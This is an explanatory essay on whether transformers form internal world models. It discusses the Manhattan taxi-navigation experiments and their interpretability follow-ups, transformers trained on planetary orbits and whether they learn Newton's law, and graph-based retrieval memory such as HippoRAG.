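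Suppose two boards differ only in the third column, which has two free spaces on one and three on the other. All seven moves are legal on both boards, so checking whether a program's next move is legal can't show whether it distinguishes them. Checking whether the program allows three more discs in the third column can, because that sequence is legal only on the board with three free spaces.

An intersection has about two exits on average, out of eight possible directions, so a random guess would be legal only about a quarter of the time. A model that nearly always picks a legal direction must encode some information about the taxi's location, but possibly much less than a full map contains.

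### The compression and distinction tests

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. They treated the taxi's current intersection and its destination together as a *state*. Two routes should allow the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states, guarantees that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

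Let *L*(*q*) be the set of continuations legal from state *q*, and let *A*(*s*) be the set of continuations the model accepts after route *s*. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

The *compression* test uses two different routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that reach the same state. A model with a coherent map should satisfy

*A*(*s*₁) = *A*(*s*₂).

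Nobody can check every continuation, so the researchers sampled 30 after *s*₁ and checked whether the model also accepted them after *s*₂. A pair failed if the model rejected any of the 30. The score is the average share of pairs that passed.

The *distinction* test uses routes that reach different states, *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and let *B′* be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. The test gives two scores:

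recall = |*B* ∩ (*A*(*s*₁) \ *A*(*s*₂))| / |*B*|

precision = |*B′* ∩ (*L*(*q*₁) \ *L*(*q*₂))| / |*B′*|

Here ∩ means "in both sets", \ means "in the first set but not the second", and the vertical bars give the number of members in a set. Recall is the share of real differences that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect Four program has a recall of zero because it accepts every move on every board.

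| Training routes | Preferred turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models score almost equally well on the older tests, shown in the first two columns of scores, but their results on the new tests differ sharply. The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but when two routes led to the same state, it failed to treat them alike half the time.

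That failure is less damning than it sounds, because the compression test is very strict. Each pair is tested on 30 continuations of 50 moves, or 1,500 moves in total. If a model had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of error on each move, only 47% of pairs would pass.

The score also depends on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues say their conclusions are stable, since a very low threshold raises the random-walk model's compression to 0.99 but cuts its distinction recall to 0.11. At an intermediate threshold of 0.01%, however, the same model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall, while the shortest-path model scored 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore much better supported than the conclusion about the random-walk model.

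### Impossible streets and forced detours

To show what the scores meant, the researchers drew a map from each model's directions. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and fed the answers to an algorithm that used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when the model made an illegal turn. Even so, the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

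The researchers also randomly changed directions in correct routes, about as often as the model made errors. The map drawn from these routes looked far more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the model's routes. Random errors therefore can't explain the model's map, but it could still be explained by a model that sometimes treats one corner as another. Such a model might then make several turns that make sense only from the wrong corner, and the algorithm would have to add a nonexistent street to connect them.

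Keyon Vafa, who led the study, drew a stronger conclusion in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), saying that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

The detour test is more relevant to Tolman's idea of a map. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A random detour used any legal move, while an adversarial one used the legal move the model ranked lowest. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

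| Training routes | No detours | 1% random | 10% random | 50% random | 75% random | 75% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 51% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one detour, and roughly the same share failed. A single forced turn was therefore apparently often enough to make a route fail. The random-walk model still performed well when half its moves were forced.

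MIT's article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) blurred this difference by reporting that detours made all the navigation models fail. The mildest test, which gave the model a 1% chance of a forced turn at each move, hardly affected the random-walk model. The article also quotes Vafa describing this test as closing 1% of the streets, although it did not close any.

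### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, but the version trained on random legal games scored 0.98, so a transformer can pass this test almost perfectly.

Their only test of full-size language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so a model should treat any further statement the same way after either pair.

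GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats. But its compression score was 0.21, and it respected only 56% of the real differences between states. Of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B did best on compression, with 0.53. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, which contradicts its own table.)

These low scores could reflect unreliable judgement as much as a missing model of the seats. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of descriptions and failed the pair if the model judged any statement differently under the two descriptions. A model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 23% of pairs. That would be a poor result for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but it would not show that the model keeps no track of the seating. All the models tested are now obsolete.

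### Inside the random-walk model

None of these tests measures how a model produces its answers. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the large random-walk model that Vafa's group had released. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a single vector. To locate the taxi in a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At the eighteenth of the model's 48 layers, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

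The original study's probe had already identified the taxi's location 99% of the time, so nobody disputed that the model encoded location. The new evidence is about the streets and whether the model uses the information it encodes.

Beckmann and colleagues tested the streets in two ways. First, they inserted an intersection's vector into the network, gave the model a move, and measured which other intersection's vector grew most. Among more than 4,500 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Second, they trained a linear probe for each direction to predict where a move that way would lead, using activations from ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, and almost never when the researchers shuffled the answers.

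The usual cautions about probes and edits apply. The insertion test can also miss streets that a model knows, since it gives much lower scores to two smaller models that navigate better. Still, both results would be hard to explain if the model had no record of which intersections connect.

The best evidence that the model uses its map comes from edits that "teleport" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its destination, and intersection T is one move south of the same destination. The correct move is east from X and north from T. The researchers subtracted the vector for X and added the vector for T, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. In a sample of 200 such cases, the model then chose the correct move for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the vectors belonged to random intersections. For 94% of the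 intersections the researchers could test across the city, the edit worked in more than half of the available cases.

The model also has a signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. The ability to head toward a destination is evidently separate from the ability to make legal moves in this model. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of the taxi's moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

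The transformer also keeps a running record of its position. When the researchers erased position information from all the earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long, they could find the taxi only 15% of the time. When they left the last six positions intact, they could find it 92% of the time. Erasing the record of the earlier moves, rather than the positions, made almost no difference. The result was similar in the later layers of Baumgartner and colleagues' exploration-trained network.

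### Thousands of intersections in a small space

Although the model's map is accurate, it still produces impossible streets, which Beckmann and colleagues trace to *superposition*, the storing of many features in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The model fits most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection vectors into 244 dimensions. That space has room for only 244 directions at right angles to one another, so the vectors have to overlap. On average, each is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. As a result, when the model signals one intersection, it also partly signals others.

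This works well as long as the signal for the true intersection is strong. In a sample of ordinary positions, that signal typically measured about 430 units, while random activity in the direction of any other intersection was about 50. A wrong intersection would need a fluctuation more than eight times the usual size to overtake the true one. In the worst failures, the signal fell to about 170, so a fluctuation 3.4 times the usual size was enough. That is very unlikely for any single intersection, but there are about 4,500 wrong ones, and if the fluctuations follow a bell curve, one or two of them will be that large at any moment. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but illegal at the true one.

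The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Random walks rarely produce this situation because they tend to end near where they began. Training destinations were typically 9 moves from the origin, while the origin-destination pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. States at least 60 moves into the ride and 20 moves from the goal made up 0.1% of ordinary states but 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test. These states accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

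Intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors, so the model is most likely to confuse two places where the same turns are allowed. It can then still make a legal turn and use its record of recent positions to recover. Vafa and others (2025) took such grouping as a sign that a model has learned only which moves are allowed, but this model also has a detailed map.

### Repairing the position signal

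In the map-drawing test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues sorted these turns by what had happened to the position signal. They removed the random activity from the part of the network that encodes position, kept the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much the probability of an illegal turn fell.

| What went wrong | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
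|---|---|---|
| A partly similar intersection became the strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection stayed strongest, but others still influenced the turn | 24% | 90% |
| The signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection became the strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop was active, along with unusually high noise | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns came from randomly sampling moves to which the model gave a very low probability. Strengthening the true signal instead of removing the noise also helped, while random edits of the same size had much less effect.

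These repairs show that the rest of the network can use the map when the position is clear. But the researchers used their knowledge of the true intersection to make the edits, so the repairs are not evidence that the model could have found the position by itself.

The repairs also leave some failures unexplained. When the researchers added the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. All of these figures should be close to perfect if the model's only problem were losing track of the taxi and the edit fully corrected it. The edit may be too crude to do that, or the model may have some other difficulty with long and unusual rides.

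### What the compression test measured

A low compression score was supposed to mean that the model didn't recognise when two routes had led to the same place. To check this, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection.

The errors came later, during the continuations. The researchers showed this by keeping the same 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changing only the destination. With destinations 1 to 4 moves away, the compression score was 0.98. With destinations at least 61 moves away, it was 0.17, and illegal turns were about 150 times as frequent. The routes to the shared intersection were identical in both conditions, so the drop can't be due to a failure to recognise the place, and the test mostly measured how reliably the model could complete a long ride.

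A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, one smaller model scored 0.40, meaning its predictions were fairly consistent with one another, but fewer than 2% of its rides avoided illegal turns.

It was therefore wrong to infer from the random-walk model's strange routes that its map was incoherent. The failures were still real, and would have been a problem for anyone relying on the model for directions. Vafa's group was also right that a model's accuracy on the next turn is weak evidence of how well it will perform on an unfamiliar ride.

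### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two models and got very different results. The table gives the share of intersections they could decode with at least 90% accuracy, the share whose vectors encoded exactly the right set of legal moves, and the share of moves for which a probe found the right next intersection.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded | Legal moves | Streets, by probe | Success with adversarial detours |
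|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 22.3% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Both shortest-path models have a working goal compass. They may handle ordinary trips roughly as a driver would with a compass and some knowledge of the usual streets. A trained probe could read the shortest-path model's position 92% of the time, but when the researchers used that probe's vectors to teleport the taxi, the edit worked in only about a fifth of cases. The model contains information about its position but seems to make little use of it in that form.

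These models score poorly partly because of how the tests define an error. Shortest-path routes never include legal turns that lead the wrong way, so the training data don't distinguish those turns from illegal ones. A model that gave nearly all its probability to the best turn would reject most legal continuations and score badly on distinction recall, even with a perfect map. The definition of an error doesn't explain the detour results, because a planner with a perfect map would calculate a new shortest path from wherever it ended up.

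These models may contain a map in a form the methods can't detect, because Beckmann and colleagues developed those methods on the random-walk model. But the behavioural and internal evidence agree, so the original conclusion is probably right here: much like the route list, these models give excellent directions but have no map they can use when something changes, such as a street closure.

A newly trained model failed in the same way. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model trained for 30 passes through the shortest-path data scored 0.11 on compression and completed 69% of routes with 1% detours, almost exactly the original figures. Training the model to predict several moves at once and to match its own later activations raised these scores only to 0.14 and 73%.

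The type of route appears to matter more than the amount of training. The noisy shortest-path model matches the random-walk model in size and design, and it processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. However, it was trained on only a third as many different routes, so variety could explain some of the gap. Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar contrast on small grids with a million training examples for each model, although their models also had different targets.

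### Having a map and using it reliably

Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller random-walk model through training. It learned which moves were legal, and roughly which way the destination lay, well before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. After 45,000 training updates, they could decode 97.6% of its intersections with at least 90% accuracy, but it completed only 59.5% of rides with detours. The model kept getting better at using its map long after the map was nearly complete. By 300,000 updates, the share of intersections they could decode had risen by just two percentage points, while the share of detour rides it completed had reached 77%.

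Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new models on the same random walks. Their design has as many layers as the large model but only 88 million weights, and they used six passes through the data instead of one. In later tests of the fully trained models by Beckmann and colleagues, the version with ordinary next-token training completed 77.5% of rides with adversarial detours, against 63.1% for the large model, and it misplaced the taxi about a third as often. Its internal map was no better, so the improvement apparently came from using the map more reliably. This is evidence against the idea that the original failures revealed a fixed limit of transformers.

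Teoh and colleagues also tried something closer to an explicit world model. During training, a small second network predicts the main model's next activation from its current activation and the next move. This pushes the main model to summarise the ride so far compactly, in a form it can update one step at a time. The second network isn't needed after training, so the finished model is still an ordinary transformer.

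In their own tests, which used only destinations within 50 moves, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. The share of valid routes with 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%, but training the model to predict several moves ahead also gave 95%. The benefit looked smaller in the tests by Beckmann and colleagues, where success with adversarial detours rose by only one point, to 78.5%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.56. The clearest gain was in the probes' accuracy on streets, which rose from 82% to 95%. These results give modest support to the engineering claim, though the addition was a training signal rather than a new part of the model.

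The taxi experiments now count somewhat against the architectural claim. They once looked like good evidence for it, because even the model with the most varied training seemed unable to form a coherent map. But next-token prediction alone produced an accurate map of thousands of intersections, and the model used it to navigate. Manhattan's streets are fixed, however, and every move has one certain result. The experiments can't show whether the same training would produce an equally good map of a changing world, or whether it would produce one from ordinary text.

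The evidence better supports the engineering claim that, where a reliable map already exists, it makes little sense to train a transformer to recover it from directions. The model trained on random walks still got lost on long rides, even though the walks covered each street about 450,000 times on average. An ordinary route planner stores the streets and searches them, so it needs no training and handles every detour correctly.

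## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

A network might forecast planets' paths without any record of the forces acting on them. In 2025, Keyon Vafa, who had led the taxi study, and three colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity. It forecast orbits very well, but when they retrained it to predict forces, its predictions followed no recognisable law. A Stanford group has since trained small transformers whose activations encode gravitational forces almost exactly, with a few general changes to training and no physics module. However, those transformers forecast orbits less accurately than others that track the shape of the orbit instead.

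### Predicting orbits and explaining them

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would appear. Isaac Newton later proposed that two bodies attract each other with a force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this explains Kepler's ellipses. It also explains cannonballs and tides, which the ellipses don't cover.

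Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network trained on orbits makes the same step. If it has learned Newton's law, it should need only a few examples to answer new questions about forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa stresses that the question is "have they done it so far?", not whether networks could ever do it.

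The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

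In new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

### The inductive bias probe

No learning method is best for every possible pattern, so each one favours some patterns over others when data are scarce. Vafa and colleagues used this to test for a world model. Their *inductive bias probe* has four steps:

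1. Choose a world model, which specifies when two inputs are in the same state.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on that dataset, meaning train it a little further, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many such datasets and check whether the predictions follow the states.

Vafa's illustration is a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The network receives only the calls. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and take four inputs:

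- "right" ends on pad 2
- "right, right, left" ends on pad 2
- "right, right" ends on pad 3
- "right, stay, right" ends on pad 3

Suppose also that the made-up dataset labels pad 2 as 0 and pad 3 as 1. One score measures whether the network treats equal states alike. It is the share of the two same-state pairs that receive the same prediction. The other score measures whether the network tells different states apart. It is the share of the four different-state pairs that receive different predictions.

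| What the network relies on | Its four predictions | Equal states treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's pad | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Whether there were three calls | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing (it always answers 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

In the real probe, a coin toss sets each state's label, so two different states often get the same label by chance. The researchers rescaled both scores to correct for this, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

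Networks trained on the frog's calls did well with two or three pads and worse with more. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures. It was most likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, just as the random-walk taxi model tended to mix up intersections with the same legal turns.

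The Othello scores are somewhat suspect, because a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks on a more natural question, whether the board held more black or white discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Coin tosses probably explain why the trained network did no better on the original test, since they gave nearly identical boards unrelated labels. Treating similar boards similarly hurts a network on that test but helps with most real questions.

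### Forces that follow no law

A planet's state consists of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates for its position relative to the sun and two for its velocity. Two orbits never match exactly, so the researchers measured how similar the network's predictions were for different orbits and compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that received the six numbers directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

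The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the rule its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a program that tries many combinations of *m*₁, *m*₂ and *r* in search of a short formula that fits. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

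| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample.

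That interpretation reads too much into the formulas. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only vary between about 0.54 and 1, whereas distance alone can change the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000 across these systems. They look more like the output of a search that found hardly any pattern than like wrong laws. The network still failed the test, but it may not have been following any law.

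The oracle also had an advantage because it was given the masses. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so no one could work out the mass from these positions. The researchers partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct force values for each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula for that network was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which correctly grows with one mass and shrinks with distance but is still wrong.

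### Three repairs

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the failure and tried to remove them one at a time.

The first problem was the bins. A transformer begins training with an unrelated random vector for each token, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa's group had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments with simple waves, the researchers found that the shortfall from a perfect map followed

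1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. The repair is to use fewer bins, or to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", which seems too strong. They measured the vectors that enter the network, and later layers may well correct them. The network's accurate orbit forecasts would be hard to explain otherwise.

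When the network used continuous coordinates, small errors built up as it fed its predictions back into itself, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Vafa's group had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues solved the instability problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, networks using continuous coordinates beat those using bins at every amount of data tested.

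Even so, no Newtonian solution appeared until the researchers limited how far back the network could look. Newton's laws are local in time. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions can compute the straight line easily, so it mainly has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

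Linear probes gave the following results:

| Positions the network could use | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At context lengths in between, the change was gradual. As the context grew, the probes recovered the ellipse better and the force worse. Forecasts also became more accurate, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This helps explain why ordinary training doesn't lead to Newton's solution. The network is trained only to predict orbits, and switching to that solution wouldn't improve its predictions.

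If a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through an orbit, it moves off its original ellipse. A network that fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions will then mispredict the later ones. The force law still applies as soon as the engine stops.

### How much the repair proves

The researchers added no equation for gravity and no separate simulator, so the result is some evidence against the architectural claim, at least for a very simple world. But the force solution depended on their choice of context length as well as on prediction. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. In the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, they write that without such general assumptions the law is "impossible to learn", but their experiments show only that it didn't appear in the settings they tried.

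The repair also would not work on the original data without changes. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit a sun with the same pull, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa's group used suns of many masses, so a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls.

A network may also contain information about the force without using it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks on several physical systems and tested whether they used quantities that a probe could read. In a network that predicted a pendulum's motion, a probe recovered the energy perfectly. Replacing the energy signal with one from another example had almost no effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of −0.01), but it changed a prediction of how far the pendulum would swing, made from the same activations (0.97).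 Whether information matters therefore depends on what the network has to predict, which fits LeCun's view that the training objective is important. The orbit network is more likely to use force than energy, because force determines how the path bends. But the evidence of Liu and colleagues comes from linear probes, and they did not repeat the original test of learning about forces from a few examples.

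Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained close copies of the original transformer, keeping the bins and next-token prediction but adding various kinds of physical guidance. Training a network to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared forecasting error from 0.86 to 0.14. The network that learned force directions best used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective for how its activations should change over time. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, its directions scored 0.54, against 0.34 for the plain network, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to being at a right angle to the true direction. A score of 0.54 is equivalent to being about 57 degrees off.

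This is an improvement, although the force results come from a single training run of each network. Gravity always points straight at the star, so a score of 0.54 means that the network still often failed to point from one known position to another, a task that requires no knowledge of Newton's law. The fine-tuning tests therefore seem to measure, in part, how well a network learns a new kind of answer from very few examples.

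Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives another reason to be careful with fine-tuning tests. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, and it formed a clear world map without receiving the coordinates. Park then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in other kinds of question if the new examples were about angles, but not if they were about distances. It had a good map in both cases, so a failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the map was missing.

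The orbit study is good evidence that accurate forecasts don't guarantee knowledge that carries over to new questions, but weaker evidence about what the network had learned. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that it had learned Kepler's solution, in which orbits are ellipses, and that a system can have a world model without having Newton's. The second claim is right, since people catch balls without solving equations. But the evidence for ellipses comes from Liu's own networks, and nobody has shown that the original network had learned them.

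Liu suggests training on more varied problems, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails. Park's results make this more plausible, because networks trained on several kinds of question formed more similar maps than networks trained on one, even when they had no questions in common. Liu also suggests making some of a transformer's attention local, but warns against a hard limit on context, since a model that can use only the last two moments would be useless for most other purposes.

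Another option is to build in more physics. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity from orbits. This supports the engineering claim for problems where people already know part of the answer.

### Networks that have read the textbook

Unlike a network trained only on orbits, a large language model has been trained on text about cannonballs, tides and satellites, and it can state Newton's law. It remains uncertain whether the model will recognise a situation in which the law applies.

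Vafa and colleagues tried this with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes". The model had to predict the other 440 outcomes. Because the masses are constant within one solar system, the outcome multiplied by the squared distance is also constant, and this rule was enough to complete the task. Most of the predictions were poor. According to an earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the formulas that best fit the predictions were *F* ∝ *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini, and *F* ∝ 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

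The formulas mean little, because the test covered only five solar systems. In three of them the true force changed by roughly 10% or less, so a formula without distance could fit quite well. The poor predictions are more informative. These models almost certainly knew the inverse-square law but didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers, at least when they also had to write out hundreds of values. All three models are now well behind the best, so the result may not hold for current ones.

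Newer tests use invented worlds, where repeating textbook physics gives the wrong answer. In one example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), gravity weakens in proportion to distance, not to its square. A language-model agent found the correct law and wrote it as a working program. It also explained that gravity naturally takes this form in two dimensions, so knowledge from its training text helped it recognise an unfamiliar law. This is a single success from a set of sample outputs, so it is weak evidence of how often agents succeed. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a similar design, with one law of ordinary physics changed in each simulated room.

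The gap between Kepler and Newton remains, though. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested language models on 118 problems from six scientific disciplines and found that a law that predicts the data well may still be scientifically invalid. The small orbit networks had the same problem, and training on physics texts doesn't automatically fix it.

The orbit experiments are probably most relevant to networks that learn directly from measurements, such as those researchers are building for biology and chemistry. Much of what scientists hope to find in those fields isn't in any textbook, so a network would have to learn it from the data.

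## Language models given an external map, memory or simulator

Researchers have attached maps, memories and simulators to language models, so we can judge whether these additions help without relying on analogies with the brain. The clearest gains come from systems in which a language model writes the rules of a game as code and a separate program searches for good moves. Graph memories help with questions that require combining facts from several documents, but stronger models can answer many of the same questions by searching repeatedly without a graph. When researchers gave agents optional access to a perfect simulator, most of the agents did worse than without it.

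### A memory that links facts

A language model's weights don't contain a company's private files or yesterday's news. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a vector. It turns the user's question into a vector too, and copies the passages with the most similar vectors into the prompt. This often fails if a passage the model needs doesn't resemble the question. Answering "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" requires one passage about Hort, an American soccer player, and another about the village where he was born, whose name isn't in the question.

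HippoRAG, a system from Ohio State University named after the hippocampus, connects such passages through a graph. Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, describe its second version, which works in four steps:

1. Before any questions arrive, a language model reads each passage and writes out its facts as triples, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". Each phrase becomes a point in the graph and each fact a link. The software also links phrases with similar meanings, and links each passage to the phrases it contains.
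2. When a question arrives, the software finds the five triples most similar to it, and a language model discards any that are irrelevant.
3. Activation spreads through the graph from the phrases in the remaining triples and, more weakly, from passages that resemble the question.
4. The language model receives the passages with the most activation and writes an answer.

For the question about Hort, ordinary retrieval returned his own page, then Horton Park in Minnesota, then Hertfordshire, apparently because the names look alike. HippoRAG 2 started its search from Montebello and ranked the village's page third. That page gives the answer, Rockland County.

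The spreading step uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who follows a random link with probability γ at each step and otherwise jumps back to one of the starting points. A point's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If the list *v* gives the probability of each starting point and *T* the probability of each move, the scores *s* satisfy

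*s* = (1 − γ)*v* + γ*sT*, so *s* = (1 − γ)*v*(*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹ = (1 − γ)*vM*.

*M* is the successor representation, as the title of *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) indicates. In the earlier three-place corridor, a walker who always restarts at B spends 67% of the time there and 17% at each end. These percentages are B's row of the table multiplied by 0.5.

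HippoRAG therefore comes close to what the Erlangen group proposed for ChatGPT. It also avoids the main weakness of a stored successor representation, because it stores the links and recalculates the scores for each question. A new document can affect the answers as soon as its links are in the graph.

### What the graph adds

Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG 2 on seven sets of questions, with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B writing the answers. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with the correct one. The average score was 38.4 without any documents, 57.0 with the best ordinary retrieval and 59.8 with HippoRAG 2, so most of the benefit came from having the documents at all. The graph helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require linking Wikipedia pages, where it raised the score from 61.5 to 71.0. On HotpotQA, a similar set, the score hardly changed.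 Building the graph from 11,656 passages with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost less than $2.

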